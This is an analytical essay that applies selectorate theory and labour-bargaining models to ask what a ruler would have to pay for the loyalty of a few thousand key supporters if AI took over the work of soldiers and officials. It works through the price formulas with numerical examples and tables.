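# Selectorate theory and the price of loyalty when AI leaves a ruler needing only a few thousand people

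## Winning coalitions and the question AI raises

Selectorate theory is a political science model of how rulers stay in power. In this model, a ruler survives by paying a group of essential supporters, called the winning coalition. The size of this group determines whether the money goes to private rewards for its members or to benefits that everyone shares. Even a dictator today depends on many people to serve as soldiers, run the ministries and pay taxes. AI may come to do much of that work. If a ruler then needed only a few thousand people, could private rewards keep them loyal cheaply, and what would happen to everyone else?

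In the basic version of the theory, the ruler can buy the loyalty of the few thousand cheaply, and everyone else can expect little. This result assumes that the ruler can replace any of these supporters, which is a fair assumption for party officials but a much less safe one for the engineers who keep an automated army running.

### Who keeps a ruler in power

Four political scientists, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith, set out selectorate theory in two 1999 papers. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* tested it on more than 2,700 leaders who held office between 1816 and 1990, and *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* applied it to war. The fullest statement of the theory is their book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

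The puzzle behind it is that autocrats stay in office longer than democratic leaders, even though democracies' economies have grown faster. *Political Instability as a Source of Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita 2000) put the average time in office at 6.7 years for the most autocratic leaders and about 3 years for the most democratic. At the typical growth rates since 1961, an economy of $10 billion would have reached $28.9 billion by 2000 under an autocracy and $58.6 billion under a democracy. Bueno de Mesquita warned that these raw averages do not establish a cause, but they are surprising if one expects good results to keep a leader in office.

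Selectorate theory starts from the premise that rulers want to stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) pointed out in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* that a leader has to hold office before pursuing any other political aim, so a reformer and a thief both have to attend to their own survival. What they must do to stay in power depends on who can remove them.

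Selectorate theory divides a country into three nested groups, the outermost being all its residents. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone who could become one of the supporters a ruler depends on. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in power. Either of these two groups can be very small. When Richard I of England died in 1199, 197 barons and the pope had to choose among three possible successors. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) counts those 198 people as the whole selectorate.

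In a modern democracy the selectorate is the electorate. Bill Clinton won the American presidency in 1992 with about 43 percent of the vote, and those voters were his winning coalition. Strictly, he needed only enough of them to pass George Bush's 38 percent.

The Soviet Union had a selectorate nearly as broad but a tiny coalition. Almost any citizen had at least a remote chance of rising to political prominence, but a small circle inside the Communist Party kept the leader in place. Although most members of the selectorate never got near power, its breadth gave the leadership ready substitutes for anyone disloyal.

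A military junta has a small coalition and a small selectorate. In Argentina, after the coup of March 1976, the commanders of the army, navy and air force formed a junta and picked the president. Both the coalition and the pool it came from consisted of senior officers. Because that pool is small, a junta that falls out with its admiral has to replace him with another admiral, whereas a Soviet leader, with a much larger selectorate, could promote a peasant's son in place of a troublesome colleague.

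### Private rewards and public goods

In each period, a ruler has revenue R to spend on private and public goods. Private goods, such as cash, state monopolies, well-paid posts and immunity from prosecution, reach only the coalition. Public goods, such as clean air, public order and open courts, reach everyone. Most real policies contain some of each. National defence protects the whole population, but a defence contract given to a crony without competition is also a private reward.

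Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain the choice between public goods and private rewards with a small example in their 2002 paper. A leader has $1,000, which can buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country or be divided among the leader's supporters. If the leader needs 10 supporters, each would get $100, so they prefer the cash. If the leader needs 100, each would get only $10, so they prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, each share is worth $20, the same as the public good.

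People outside the coalition don't count in this calculation. In a country of a million people, the public good would be worth $20 million in total, but a leader with 10 essential supporters would still do better politically by handing out the $1,000. When the leader needs 100 supporters, outsiders get the $20 as a by-product of the leader's effort to please insiders. The result doesn't depend on whether the leader is kind. The theory therefore has bleak implications for a population whose support a ruler doesn't need.

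At any time a challenger may try to win over members of the ruler's coalition with a better offer. The price of loyalty is the least the ruler must spend in total to prevent this. It is usually less than the entire revenue, even though a challenger can promise to give all of it away, because a challenger has trouble making promises about the future. In *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), a talk at Harvard's Growth Lab, Bueno de Mesquita described the challenger's offer as a very large payment today, up to the contents of the palace, with no credible commitment to keep the recipients on tomorrow. Once in office, the new ruler will choose from the available people and keep those with the strongest personal attachment, called affinity in the theory, and the defectors may not be among them.

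How much a supporter has to fear from this depends on the size of both groups. If the new ruler will need only a few people and can choose them from millions, a defector has little chance of a lasting place, and the present ruler can keep that supporter loyal for much less than the challenger is offering. If the pool is hardly larger than the coalition, the defector will probably get a place, and the present ruler has to pay more. Supporters who have survived several reshuffles also grow surer of their position, Bueno de Mesquita said in the same talk, and the ruler can then pay them less to stay loyal.

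### How AI might reduce the number of people a ruler needs

The argument that AI will shrink the group a ruler depends on is that it reduces the need for soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Military force has always required personnel and government has required civil servants, and either group can refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the effects of advanced AI, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace both with systems loyal to one person. Von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) argues that rulers extended the vote partly because they wanted mass armies, taxes to pay for wars and, later, an educated workforce, and that automation weakens the need for the soldiers and the workers in particular. On taxes, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, compares an AI-powered state with a rentier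 state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less reason to heed its citizens. A government loses little by rolling back the liberties of people who contribute little to the treasury.

Only some of the people in this argument, including some soldiers, belong to a winning coalition. The 2001 paper counts Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard as part of the coalition that kept him in power, so replacing a guardsman with a machine would reduce W directly. Ordinary taxpayers in a dictatorship were never in the coalition. They matter to the ruler because they produce the revenue, which the basic model treats as a fixed sum, and because they might revolt, a danger that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added to the theory in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. Automation could therefore leave W unchanged and still remove most of a ruler's reasons to care about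 the population.

AI would also leave some people whom the ruler still needs. The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, which broadly shares these fears, concedes that autonomous forces will still require supply chains, maintenance and organisation. Von Knebel notes that skilled people remain a bottleneck in AI development, though this gives a state no reason to educate the wider population. Key workers are the people whose labour a ruler still cannot replace with either AI or other people. They are not necessarily the winning coalition of the automated state, so selectorate theory may not directly give the price of their loyalty.

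### One of a number, or needed in person

That step is mistaken, or at least it needs an argument that the theory does not supply. In the 2002 model, every member of the selectorate counts equally towards a winning coalition, and all have the same tastes. As a result, when personal attachments to the leader are weak enough, any W members of the selectorate can serve as the coalition. With a selectorate of 20 and a coalition of 5, there are 15,504 possible coalitions. The leader will have favourites, since a supporter with more affinity for the leader costs a little less to keep, but no particular supporter is indispensable. One who demands double the going rate can expect to be replaced by one of the other fifteen.

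An ordinary coalition member can demand no more than a substitute would accept, but a key worker may be able to demand many times more. A ruler's drones might depend on a control system that only forty engineers understand, and training another might take two years. Eager party members can't replace an engineer who walks out. If the other thirty-nine can cover the work, the ruler can tolerate the loss. But if this engineer alone understands some vital part, the ruler faces two years without it, and the engineer can ask for a share of whatever those two years are worth. Economists call this hold-up power, the ability of one person to demand a large share because nothing works without that person. The limit on the engineer's demands is the damage a refusal would do.

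So the number of supporters a ruler needs is a poor guide to the price of their loyalty. Three thousand supporters drawn from a selectorate of thirty million are easy to replace and can therefore demand less than three thousand specialists with no trained successors. The specialists' power also depends on how their work is organised. If a team cannot be replaced as a whole but any one member can be spared, the members have power only if they refuse together.

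The winning coalition and the key workers can overlap. A general who commands the palace guard and alone holds the codes for its weapons belongs to both groups. A provincial party secretary may belong to the coalition even though a hundred colleagues could do the job. A technician who keeps a chip factory running may have no say in who governs. If the technician stops work, the ruler loses revenue or equipment, perhaps disastrously, but the technician has not chosen a challenger, and there may not be one.

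The theory does allow for supporters who are hard to replace. In the 2001 paper, a ruler falls when members of the coalition defect to a rival and the ruler cannot quickly find others to take their places. The ruler's survival therefore depends heavily on how long replacement takes. The Soviet leadership could simply promote someone, whereas the ruler with the drones would need two years. In some places, according to the same paper, one supporter also carries far more weight than another. Its example is the many Indian constituencies where a local patron could deliver a whole bloc of votes, so party leaders had to satisfy a few patrons rather than the multitude of voters they seemed to need.

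In *The Logic of Political Survival*, the number of supporters a ruler needs depends on which qualities membership requires and how widely people in the selectorate share them. If a useful supporter in an automated state has to be able to run the AI systems, then AI shrinks the selectorate along with the coalition, since most of the population no longer qualifies. Suppose the ruler needs a few thousand supporters and only six thousand people qualify. Any new ruler would need about half of that pool, so a defector would have a good chance of joining the new coalition. The current ruler would therefore probably have to pay these supporters more than the same number drawn from millions, even before anyone exercises hold-up power. A smaller coalition is cheaper to keep loyal if the pool of substitutes stays large, but AI may well shrink that pool.

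No single kind of evidence can settle whether AI will leave a ruler needing only a few thousand people, or what their loyalty would then cost. Formal models can show what price follows from a given assumption about replaceability, but not which assumption fits a government that runs on AI. In laboratory experiments, researchers can change the size of a coalition and hold everything else constant, but the stakes are far lower than in a palace coup. Country statistics concern real rulers, but researchers have to infer W, the size of the winning coalition, from ratings of political institutions. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, objected that the method in the 2003 book biases its estimates of the effect of coalition size. Bribery records from Peru show the prices that judges, politicians and media owners actually took, though all come from one country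 and one paymaster. Pay and resignations at AI companies are the closest evidence on the key workers themselves, except that these people can leave for a competitor without fearing for their lives. Scenario studies address the future case directly, but they have to rely on argument because no ruler has yet governed with so few people.

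## What the basic model says a small coalition costs

Selectorate theory can calculate the price of loyalty from only the ruler's revenue, the number of supporters the ruler must keep, the number of people who could replace them, and the cost of the public good that the government might provide instead. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at the University of Chicago (not Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who helped found the theory), does this calculation in his lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*. The slides use a single round of play and no math beyond fractions. The full model has many rounds and gives very different prices, but it is hard to follow without the simple version.

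### One round of play

The game has a ruler, a challenger and a population, S of whom belong to the selectorate. The ruler already has a coalition of W supporters. Whoever governs controls revenue R and can spend it on a public good and on private payments of x to each coalition member. The public good costs p in total and is worth 1 to each citizen, and the government either provides it or doesn't. The ruler keeps the rest of the revenue.

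The ruler moves first, offering a payment with or without a public good. The challenger then makes an offer from the same budget, and each member of the selectorate backs whichever of the two offers more. The ruler loses power if even one member of the coalition defects.

If the ruler survives, all W supporters keep their places and receive x. If the challenger wins, a new coalition forms, and every member of the selectorate, including the defector who made the victory possible, has the same chance, W/S, of a place in it. So a promise of x is worth x from the ruler but only (W/S)x from the challenger.

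### The challenger's best offer

A challenger who loses gets nothing, and so will offer to spend the entire revenue. Suppose all of it goes on private payments. Each member of the new coalition would receive R/W, and a potential defector has a W/S chance of being one of them. The offer is worth

(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S.

The size of the coalition, W, cancels out of the value of the challenger's offer, because a smaller coalition makes each payment larger and the chance of receiving one smaller in exact proportion. The value still depends on the size of the pool.

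The challenger could instead provide the public good and divide what remains. That offer is worth (R − p)/S + 1, which is more than R/S when p is less than S.

### The ruler's cheapest winning reply

The ruler has to match this value for each of the W supporters, and wants to do so for as little as possible. Providing the public good saves the ruler from paying each supporter one more unit in cash, so it is worthwhile only if p is less than W. The price of loyalty then depends on where p falls:

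- If p is greater than S, neither side provides the public good, and the price is (W/S)R.
- If p lies between W and S, only the challenger would provide it, and the price is (W/S)(R − p) + W. The extra W is one unit for each supporter, to make up for the public good they go without.
- If p is less than W, both sides provide it, and the price is (W/S)(R − p) + p.

Strictly, the ruler adds a trifle to break the tie.

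The fraction W/S appears in all three formulas and is why a large selectorate makes supporters loyal. In *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) show that, with private payments only, a challenger has to offer at least S/W times as much as the ruler pays. Supporters don't have to like the ruler or believe in the regime to stay loyal, because if they defect they will probably be left out of the challenger's coalition.

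### Four coalitions and one budget

Suppose a unit is $10,000. A state has revenue of 200 million units, or $2 trillion, and could provide a public good for 20 million units, or $200 billion. The formulas give these prices:

| Coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Price of loyalty | Share of revenue | Cash per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 80 million | $1.1 trillion | 55% | $22,500 |
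| 4,000 | 80 million | $130 million | 0.0065% | $32,500 |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | $1 trillion | 50% | $250 million |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $2 trillion | 100% | $500 million |

A coalition of 40 million out of 80 million is roughly a democracy. The public good costs 20 million units, which is less than W, so the ruler provides it. The price of loyalty is that 20 million plus half of the remaining 180 million, or 110 million units.

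With 4,000 supporters and the same 80 million people eligible, W/S is one in 20,000. That fraction of 180 million units is 9,000, and another 4,000 units make up for the missing public good. The total of 13,000 units is $130 million, or $32,500 per supporter, and is less than a hundredth of one percent of revenue. The challenger promises each future coalition member $450 million, but a current supporter is right to turn this down, because a one in 20,000 chance of receiving it is worth $22,500, plus $10,000 for the public good.

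These 4,000 people are no better off than the voters who keep the democrat in office. Each voter gets $22,500 in cash and a public good worth $10,000, while each member of the small coalition gets $32,500 in cash. The totals are equal because the challenger's offer depends only on S, which is 80 million in both states. The ruler saves money by having so few people to pay. Gehlbach and colleagues likewise see no pampered elite in highly personal dictatorships, where the leader can steal from the inner circle as well as from the population and still survive.

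If only 8,000 people are eligible, a defector has an even chance of receiving $500 million, so the ruler must pay each supporter $250 million. The total price rises almost 7,700-fold, although the coalition is no larger. With a selectorate of 100,000, the price is $20 million a head, or $80 billion in all. If the selectorate is exactly the 4,000 people already in the coalition, a defector is sure of a place under the new ruler, and the present ruler has to hand over everything. The slides assume that W is smaller than S, so the price can approach this limit but not reach it.

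A small coalition is therefore cheap only if its members can be replaced from a large pool. Suppose AI cuts the number of supporters a ruler needs from 40 million to 4,000, and the price of their loyalty was $1.1 trillion before the cut. If everyone else remains eligible to join the coalition, that price falls by a factor of more than 8,000. If only the 8,000 people who can run the AI systems remain eligible, it falls only to $1 trillion.

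The pattern doesn't depend on the public good being all or nothing. In an earlier version of *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, the government chooses how much of it to provide, and each further amount is worth less than the one before. The price then works out to (W/S)R + W ln(S/W), where ln is the natural logarithm. For 4,000 supporters out of 80 million, that is about $496 million, or $124,000 each. For 4,000 out of 8,000, it is still $1 trillion.

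### What changes when defectors get their money first

Gehlbach and colleagues point out a flaw in the single-round model in a footnote. The challenger can make a binding promise about how much each coalition member will receive, but not about who the members will be. It isn't obvious why anyone would trust a promise about the amount but not one about membership.

The full model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, published in 2002 and at greater length in the 2003 book, removes the inconsistency by repeating the game indefinitely. Those who help the challenger into office form a transition coalition and are paid in that same round. The new ruler learns which people he or she prefers only afterwards, and then reshuffles the coalition. The first payment is therefore certain, and the chance W/S applies only to later rounds.

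This makes defection far more attractive. Let δ be the value today of a dollar due next round, so that 0.9 means 90 cents, and let m be the price of loyalty per round. With private payments only, a supporter who stays gets m/W in every round. A defector gets R/W at once, and then a W/S chance of m/W in each round after that. Setting the two equal gives

m = (1 − δ)R / (1 − δW/S).

This is the 2002 equation with the public good left out and with every dollar worth as much as the last. Leaving out the public good does no harm for a coalition of 4,000, which would always prefer the cash. The democracy needs a slightly longer calculation that includes it. If a round is a year and δ is 0.9, the prices in the example become:

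| Coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Single-round price | Repeated-play price | Cash per supporter, repeated play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 80 million | $1.1 trillion | $527 billion | $8,200 |
| 4,000 | 80 million | $130 million | $200 billion | $50 million |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | $1 trillion | $364 billion | $91 million |

A larger selectorate still lowers the price of loyalty, but by much less. Extending eligibility from 8,000 people to 80 million now saves the ruler less than half of the bill, whereas in the single-round version it saved nearly all of it. However large the selectorate grows, the price never falls below (1 − δ)R, which here is a tenth of revenue. Shrinking the coalition further doesn't save the ruler much either. With 400 supporters instead of 4,000, the total would still be $200 billion, or $500 million each. So the claim that a ruler can buy a few thousand people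 for next to nothing depends on the single-round version, in which defectors risk exclusion before they have received anything.

The floor falls as supporters become more patient. If δ is 0.99, the 4,000 supporters from the large pool cost $20 billion, or $5 million each. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues remark that this reverses the usual view that patience helps people cooperate. Patient supporters care more about the steady income that only the present ruler can guarantee, so the ruler pays them less.

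The length of a round matters just as much, because it determines how long defectors share all of the challenger's revenue before the reshuffle. If the yearly rate of patience stays the same but a new ruler reshuffles the coalition within a month, defectors share one month's revenue instead of a year's, and the floor falls to roughly $17.5 billion a year. If the new ruler can't do without them for two years, perhaps because training replacements takes that long, the floor rises to about $380 billion a year. People who are slow to replace are therefore expensive even in a model that treats every member of the selectorate as a possible substitute.

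The full model also includes diminishing returns, meaning that an extra million dollars is worth less to someone who already has fifty million. This helps the ruler, because a defector's reward comes mostly as one enormous payment, while a loyal supporter receives a steady income. If the value of a payment grows with its square root, a common choice in such models, the price of 4,000 supporters drops from $200 billion to $20 billion when they are drawn from 80 million people, and from $364 billion to $66 billion when they are drawn from 8,000. The smaller pool is then more than three times as expensive as the larger one, so diminishing returns restore some of the advantage of having many substitutes.

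### What it takes to bring the ruler down

The repeated-play table omits the ruler whose 4,000 supporters are the whole selectorate, because the result reverses in that case. In the slides, that ruler falls after losing a single supporter, but in the 2002 model the ruler falls only if the challenger also assembles a coalition of W. When W is more than about half of S, preventing this costs less than keeping the ruler's own coalition together, and the ruler needs to hold only S − W + 1 people. Here the challenger needs all 4,000 people, so the ruler needs to hold only one. At the same patience as before, the ruler pays that person about $50 million a year and nobody else needs to be paid for loyalty, whereas the total in the single-round version was $2 trillion.

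The answer for an automated state depends on what happens when somebody defects. If any government needs all 4,000 people to function, one well-paid loyalist can make every takeover fail. But this protects the ruler only against a rival government. One person who stops work could still bring down the current government, and the model doesn't cover this because it describes rivals competing to pay supporters and leaves out workers and revenue.

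Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a version in which the challenger doesn't have to assemble a coalition. The challenger then only has to pull the ruler's support below W, and can spend the whole budget on the few defectors needed. A ruler with exactly 4,000 supporters can't compete, because the challenger could offer a full year's revenue to a single person. At the same level of patience, the ruler would have to pay every supporter $200 billion a year to be safe.

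The ruler can lower the cost of loyalty by keeping more supporters than necessary. With 8,000 on the payroll and 4,000 needed, the challenger must win over 4,001 people, and the ruler's total cost falls to about $400 billion, far less than with no spare supporters. This works only if there are spare people to hire, so it doesn't help the ruler whose specialists are the only ones in the country.

### Learning whom to keep

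In the 2002 model, a new ruler learns on taking office which supporters he or she likes, reshuffles once, and keeps the same people from then on, so they can rely fully on the ruler's promises. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) replaces this with gradual learning. In each period the ruler has some chance of identifying each supporter he or she dislikes, and replaces those identified. The process takes time because supporters hide their feelings and the ruler assures everyone that they are safe. Two of Fidel Castro's 21 original ministers had gone by the end of 1959, and he replaced four more in 1960.

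Suppose the leader wants to keep half of the original supporters and has a 20 percent chance per period of spotting each of the others. A remaining supporter's risk of removal is then 10 percent in the first period, about 5 percent after five periods, and 2 percent after ten. Because this risk falls over time, long-serving supporters cost less, and a new leader has to pay more up front.

Supporters' loyalty therefore costs less when they fear that a challenger would replace them, and more when they fear that their current ruler will. A ruler who visibly automates the coalition's jobs one after another would permanently be in the position of a new leader and would have to pay supporters accordingly.

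Supporters also need to believe that the ruler will still be in power to reward them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, found that when a leader was expected to die early, overthrow became much more likely, especially where the coalition was small. A supporter who doesn't expect future private rewards has little reason to turn down a windfall now.

Even a healthy and secure ruler may be tempted to cheat supporters. Roger Myerson's *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) uses this problem to explain why rulers might accept institutions that let their supporters depose them. Gehlbach and colleagues give a small example in which two notables help a ruler through two crises and expect a wage in between. Suppose that surviving is worth 5 to the ruler, each notable needs a wage of 2, and the ruler has a 70 percent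 chance of surviving the second crisis with only one of them. Paying both leaves the ruler with 1. Paying only one gives an expected 3.5 minus the wage of 2, which leaves 1.5. If the notables can't see each other's pay, the ruler cheats one of them. They can foresee this, so they may not help in the first crisis either. If they meet in a council where both learn of any missed payment, they can agree to abandon a ruler who cheats either of them. The ruler then pays both and is safer. The selectorate model leaves this problem out and calculates the price of loyalty as if supporters believed what the ruler tells them.

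### Fixed revenue, identical supporters and a taste for money

Three more of the model's simplifications matter for AI. In the 2002 model, revenue is a fixed amount that arrives every round whatever the supporters do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues relax this assumption in other work, where the ruler sets a tax rate and citizens decide how hard to work. A ruler with a small coalition taxes citizens heavily, up to the point where a higher rate would lose more revenue by discouraging work than it would bring in. If machines produced most of the revenue, the fixed-revenue assumption would fit the state better than it fits any government today, since hardly anyone would need an incentive to work.

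The model would still be wrong about the people who keep the machines running, because they can change how much revenue there is as well as who spends it. Extra revenue from AI doesn't make loyalty more affordable when the pool is small, because the challenger can promise the new money too. If the ruler needs 4,000 supporters from a pool of 8,000, doubling revenue doubles the price of their loyalty.

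The supporters in the model are also identical, and the ruler pays them all the same. They come from one selectorate, so there is only one value of W/S. A real coalition in an automated state might include 3,960 officials whom the ruler could replace from a population of millions and 40 engineers replaceable only from a pool of eighty. Neither group's ratio gives the price of the whole coalition, and averaging the two would hide the engineers, who are likely to be the most expensive supporters.

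Finally, money is almost all that supporters want. They also feel some affinity for the ruler, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues deliberately keep this small. When they let it grow large enough, the ruler can hold a minority coalition together without paying anything. Affinity gives a large pool a second advantage. In the model, affinities are evenly spread from hostile to devoted, and the ruler recruits from the devoted end. A ruler who needs 4,000 people out of 80 million can fill every place with devoted supporters, but one who needs 4,000 out of 8,000 has to recruit down to the middle of the range, where people have no particular feeling for the ruler and will want full payment.

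The slides also leave out fear. A defector whom the new ruler drops goes unpaid but suffers no other harm. Melnick and colleagues note that removal from a coalition can mean a prison camp or death. If supporters expect that from the challenger, they will stay for less money than the formulas suggest. Principle can instead make supporters harder to buy. In the slides and the 2002 model, supporters only choose between two paymasters, and nobody orders them to do anything. Melnick and colleagues do let the coalition decide whether to suppress a rebellion, but they treat suppression as a cost that large enough rewards can outweigh. A technician might accept $50 million a year to back one ruler over another and still refuse to turn the drones on a crowd.

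## Bargaining and bribery models: irreplaceable workers and joint refusal

Unlike the supporters in the selectorate model, key workers can cut off the ruler's revenue by stopping work, so the ruler has to bargain with them over their share of what they produce. Labour economists have modelled this kind of bargaining inside firms, and their models can be used to calculate how much a ruler would have to pay a key worker.

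### Bargaining one at a time

Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, worked out what employees earn when neither they nor their employer can commit to a wage. In their earlier working paper, *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (1993), they had in mind managers and key engineers, who are important enough to negotiate for themselves.

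In the model, any worker can quit or reopen wage talks at any time before production begins, and the employer can dismiss anyone. The employer can't bring in new people before then, because training takes too long. The employer and each worker split evenly the gain from staying together. Both know that if the worker leaves, the employer will have to renegotiate with everyone who remains.

Suppose a ruler's system earns $6 million and is run by two technicians who have no other way to earn money. The ruler and each technician split evenly what the two of them gain from the technician staying. If the system needs both technicians, losing either would leave the ruler with nothing, so all three get $2 million. If one technician is enough, losing the other would not reduce revenue, but the one who remains would be irreplaceable and could demand half of it, leaving the ruler with $3 million. By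 keeping both, the ruler pays each technician $1 million and keeps $4 million, which is $1 million more than with only one.

These amounts are Shapley values, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint gain according to what each person contributes. In the calculation, the ruler and the technicians arrive in random order, and each collects whatever their arrival adds to the group's earnings. A person's Shapley value is the average of what they collect over all possible orders. When the system needs both technicians, the group earns nothing until all three people are present, so the last to arrive collects the whole $6 million. Each has a one in three chance of being last, so each person's Shapley value is $2 million.

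The same reasoning covers larger numbers. Let revenue R require at least k of the ruler's n workers. The ruler's arrival adds R if k workers are already there, and otherwise adds nothing. The ruler is equally likely to arrive at any of n + 1 positions, and n + 1 − k of them come after at least k workers. The ruler therefore keeps

R × (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

and the workers share the rest. With the $2 trillion of revenue from the earlier examples, the results are:

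| Workers needed (k) | Workers on hand (n) | Ruler's share | Ruler keeps | Each worker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.025% | $500 million | $500 million |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 50% | $1 trillion | $125 million |
| 400 | 4,000 | 90% | $1.8 trillion | $50 million |

A ruler who needs every one of 4,000 workers ends up with no more of the revenue than any one of them. If any 400 of them could do the work, all 4,000 together would cost the ruler a tenth of revenue.

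The workers' combined share, k/(n + 1), is almost the same as W/S in the single-round selectorate model, except that n counts only people who already know how to do the job, rather than all citizens eligible for the coalition.

Having 4,001 workers when only 4,000 are needed doubles the ruler's income to $1 billion, although the extra person adds nothing to revenue. To keep a tenth of revenue, the ruler would need 444 spare workers. Stole and Zwiebel found that employers in this position deliberately hire too many people. In one of their examples, the first worker produces 6 and the second adds only 1, though either could earn 2 elsewhere. Hiring the second is therefore wasteful, but it lowers the wage from 4 to 2⅓ and raises the employer's profit from 2 to 2⅓.

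A ruler will also accept worse equipment if it depends less on the last few workers. A system that earns $2 trillion and needs all 4,000 people leaves the ruler with $500 million. One that earns half as much but can run with any 400 of them leaves the ruler with $900 billion. Rulers therefore have a reason to automate key jobs even when the machines do them badly.

### Queues, threats and time

The equal shares depend on how the bargaining proceeds. Stole and Zwiebel also described a game, meant to produce equal shares, in which the employer settles with one worker after another. *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* (Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio, 2018) showed that the first worker to settle in this game gets a larger share. A dollar conceded to the first worker leaves a dollar less to divide with the second, whose wage falls by 50 cents. The employer therefore loses only the other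 50 cents, and so concedes more to the first worker. If the $6 million system needs both technicians, the first gets $3 million, while the second and the ruler get $1.5 million each.

Each additional irreplaceable worker in the queue halves what the ruler keeps, so twenty of them would leave the ruler less than a millionth of revenue. Brügemann and colleagues found that equal shares, which are better for the ruler, return if a worker who turns down an offer goes to the back of the queue. Equal shares also return, under some assumptions about what workers believe, if workers can't see one another's deals. The original argument that equal shares are the only stable outcome still holds too, so the table above is a reasonable middle case, though a ruler who depends on 4,000 irreplaceable people could do even worse.

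A dictator can also threaten anyone who walks out. If the punishment is as bad for a worker as losing $100 million, then under the even-split rule the ruler should keep $100 million more than each worker earns. But when all 4,000 workers are irreplaceable, that $100 million is spread across 4,000 wages, so each falls by only about $25,000. This result assumes workers hold out for an even split despite the threat, and frightened people may settle for much less.

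Having time to train replacements is a more dependable help to the ruler. *A Theory of the Firm with Non‐binding Employment Contracts* (Wolinsky, 2000) studies a firm that can replace workers from one period to the next, so wage bargains and changes in the workforce affect each other. A ruler who would need two years to replace an engineer can start training a successor before any dispute begins, though the engineer has good reason not to help.

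### Bargaining as one body

Suppose instead that all 4,000 workers form a union, which splits the revenue evenly with the ruler. The union gets $1 trillion, or $250 million per member. If the ruler needs only 400 of them, this is five times what each would earn by bargaining alone. If the ruler needs all 4,000, it is half what each would earn alone.

Irreplaceable workers lose by bargaining together. When the ruler needs all 4,000 workers, each can stop everything alone and claims a full share, whereas a union is one party with one share. Replaceable workers can't stop everything alone, so they gain by forming a union that can. A union goes from helping workers to hurting them when the ruler needs more than about half of the workforce. With 8,000 workers and 4,000 needed, joint and separate bargaining give almost the same result.

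The idea goes back to *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988), which models one firm and two groups of workers who decide before bargaining whether to organise together. The groups form a joint union if they are substitutes, meaning that one group can do the other's work, and stay separate if they are complements, meaning that each group's work is worth more when the other is there too. The model supports the direction of the result, but because it has only two groups, it doesn't establish that a bloc of 4,000 individuals would get half. That figure comes from assuming an even split.

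Stole and Zwiebel connected the two cases with an example of two workers who together produce 6. If the first contributes 4 and the second adds 2, the employer keeps 3⅓ after bargaining with them separately. If the first contributes only 2 and the second adds 4, the employer keeps 2⅔. A union would leave the employer with 3 in both cases, so the workers want one only in the first. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, derived a more general condition for when people gain by merging their claims, which also depends on how complementary those people are. Aghadadashli and Wey (2015) reached the same conclusion as Horn and Wolinsky in a model where two unions bargain with a firm one after the other.

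A workforce of officials and specialists may therefore struggle to stay united. Upmann and Müller (2014), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, used a model with two types of labour. They found that at least one type always does better with its own union and concluded that joint unions are rather unstable. If the ruler could spare several thousand officials but not forty engineers, the engineers would have little reason to share a union with the officials, even though the officials would badly want them as members.

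A union also gets its half only if it can stop the work. A ruler who needs any 400 of 4,000 people can carry on unless at least 3,601 refuse. If the ruler persuades 400 members to keep working, the strike fails and the other 3,600 have no leverage to claim a share of the revenue. The union's strength therefore depends on how much the ruler would have to pay to get enough members to break the strike.

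### Buying a group for less than one person

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that bribing five people can cost much less than bribing one, and may cost almost nothing. Suppose five engineers vote on whether to switch on a system that will watch the whole population, and three yes votes are enough. Each engineer would dislike the system being switched on as much as losing $10 million. The ruler promises each of them $1 for a yes vote, and another $10 million if that vote is pivotal, meaning that the system would not have been switched on without it. A yes vote is pivotal only if exactly two of the other engineers vote yes.

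| Yes votes among the other four | Engineer votes no | Engineer votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | $0 | gains $1 |
| 2 | $0 | loses $10 million, receives $10 million + $1 |
| 3 or 4 | loses $10 million | loses $10 million, receives $1 |

Each engineer is a dollar better off voting yes, whatever the others do. All five vote yes, so no single vote is pivotal and the ruler owes only $5. The decision costs the engineers the equivalent of $50 million. A single engineer with sole authority would have demanded $10 million.

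The offer works because none of the engineers can prevent the outcome alone. Discussing it beforehand doesn't help, because even if all five agree to vote no, each still gains by breaking the agreement. The same reasoning applies if a system needs three of five engineers on duty, since coming to work then counts as voting yes.

Dal Bó offers this as a possible explanation for why interest groups that lobby seem to get favours worth far more than they spend. In the American data Dal Bó cites, the ratio averages around 10,000 to one. The figures suggest that political favours can be very cheap, but they don't show that lobbyists use contracts like this one.

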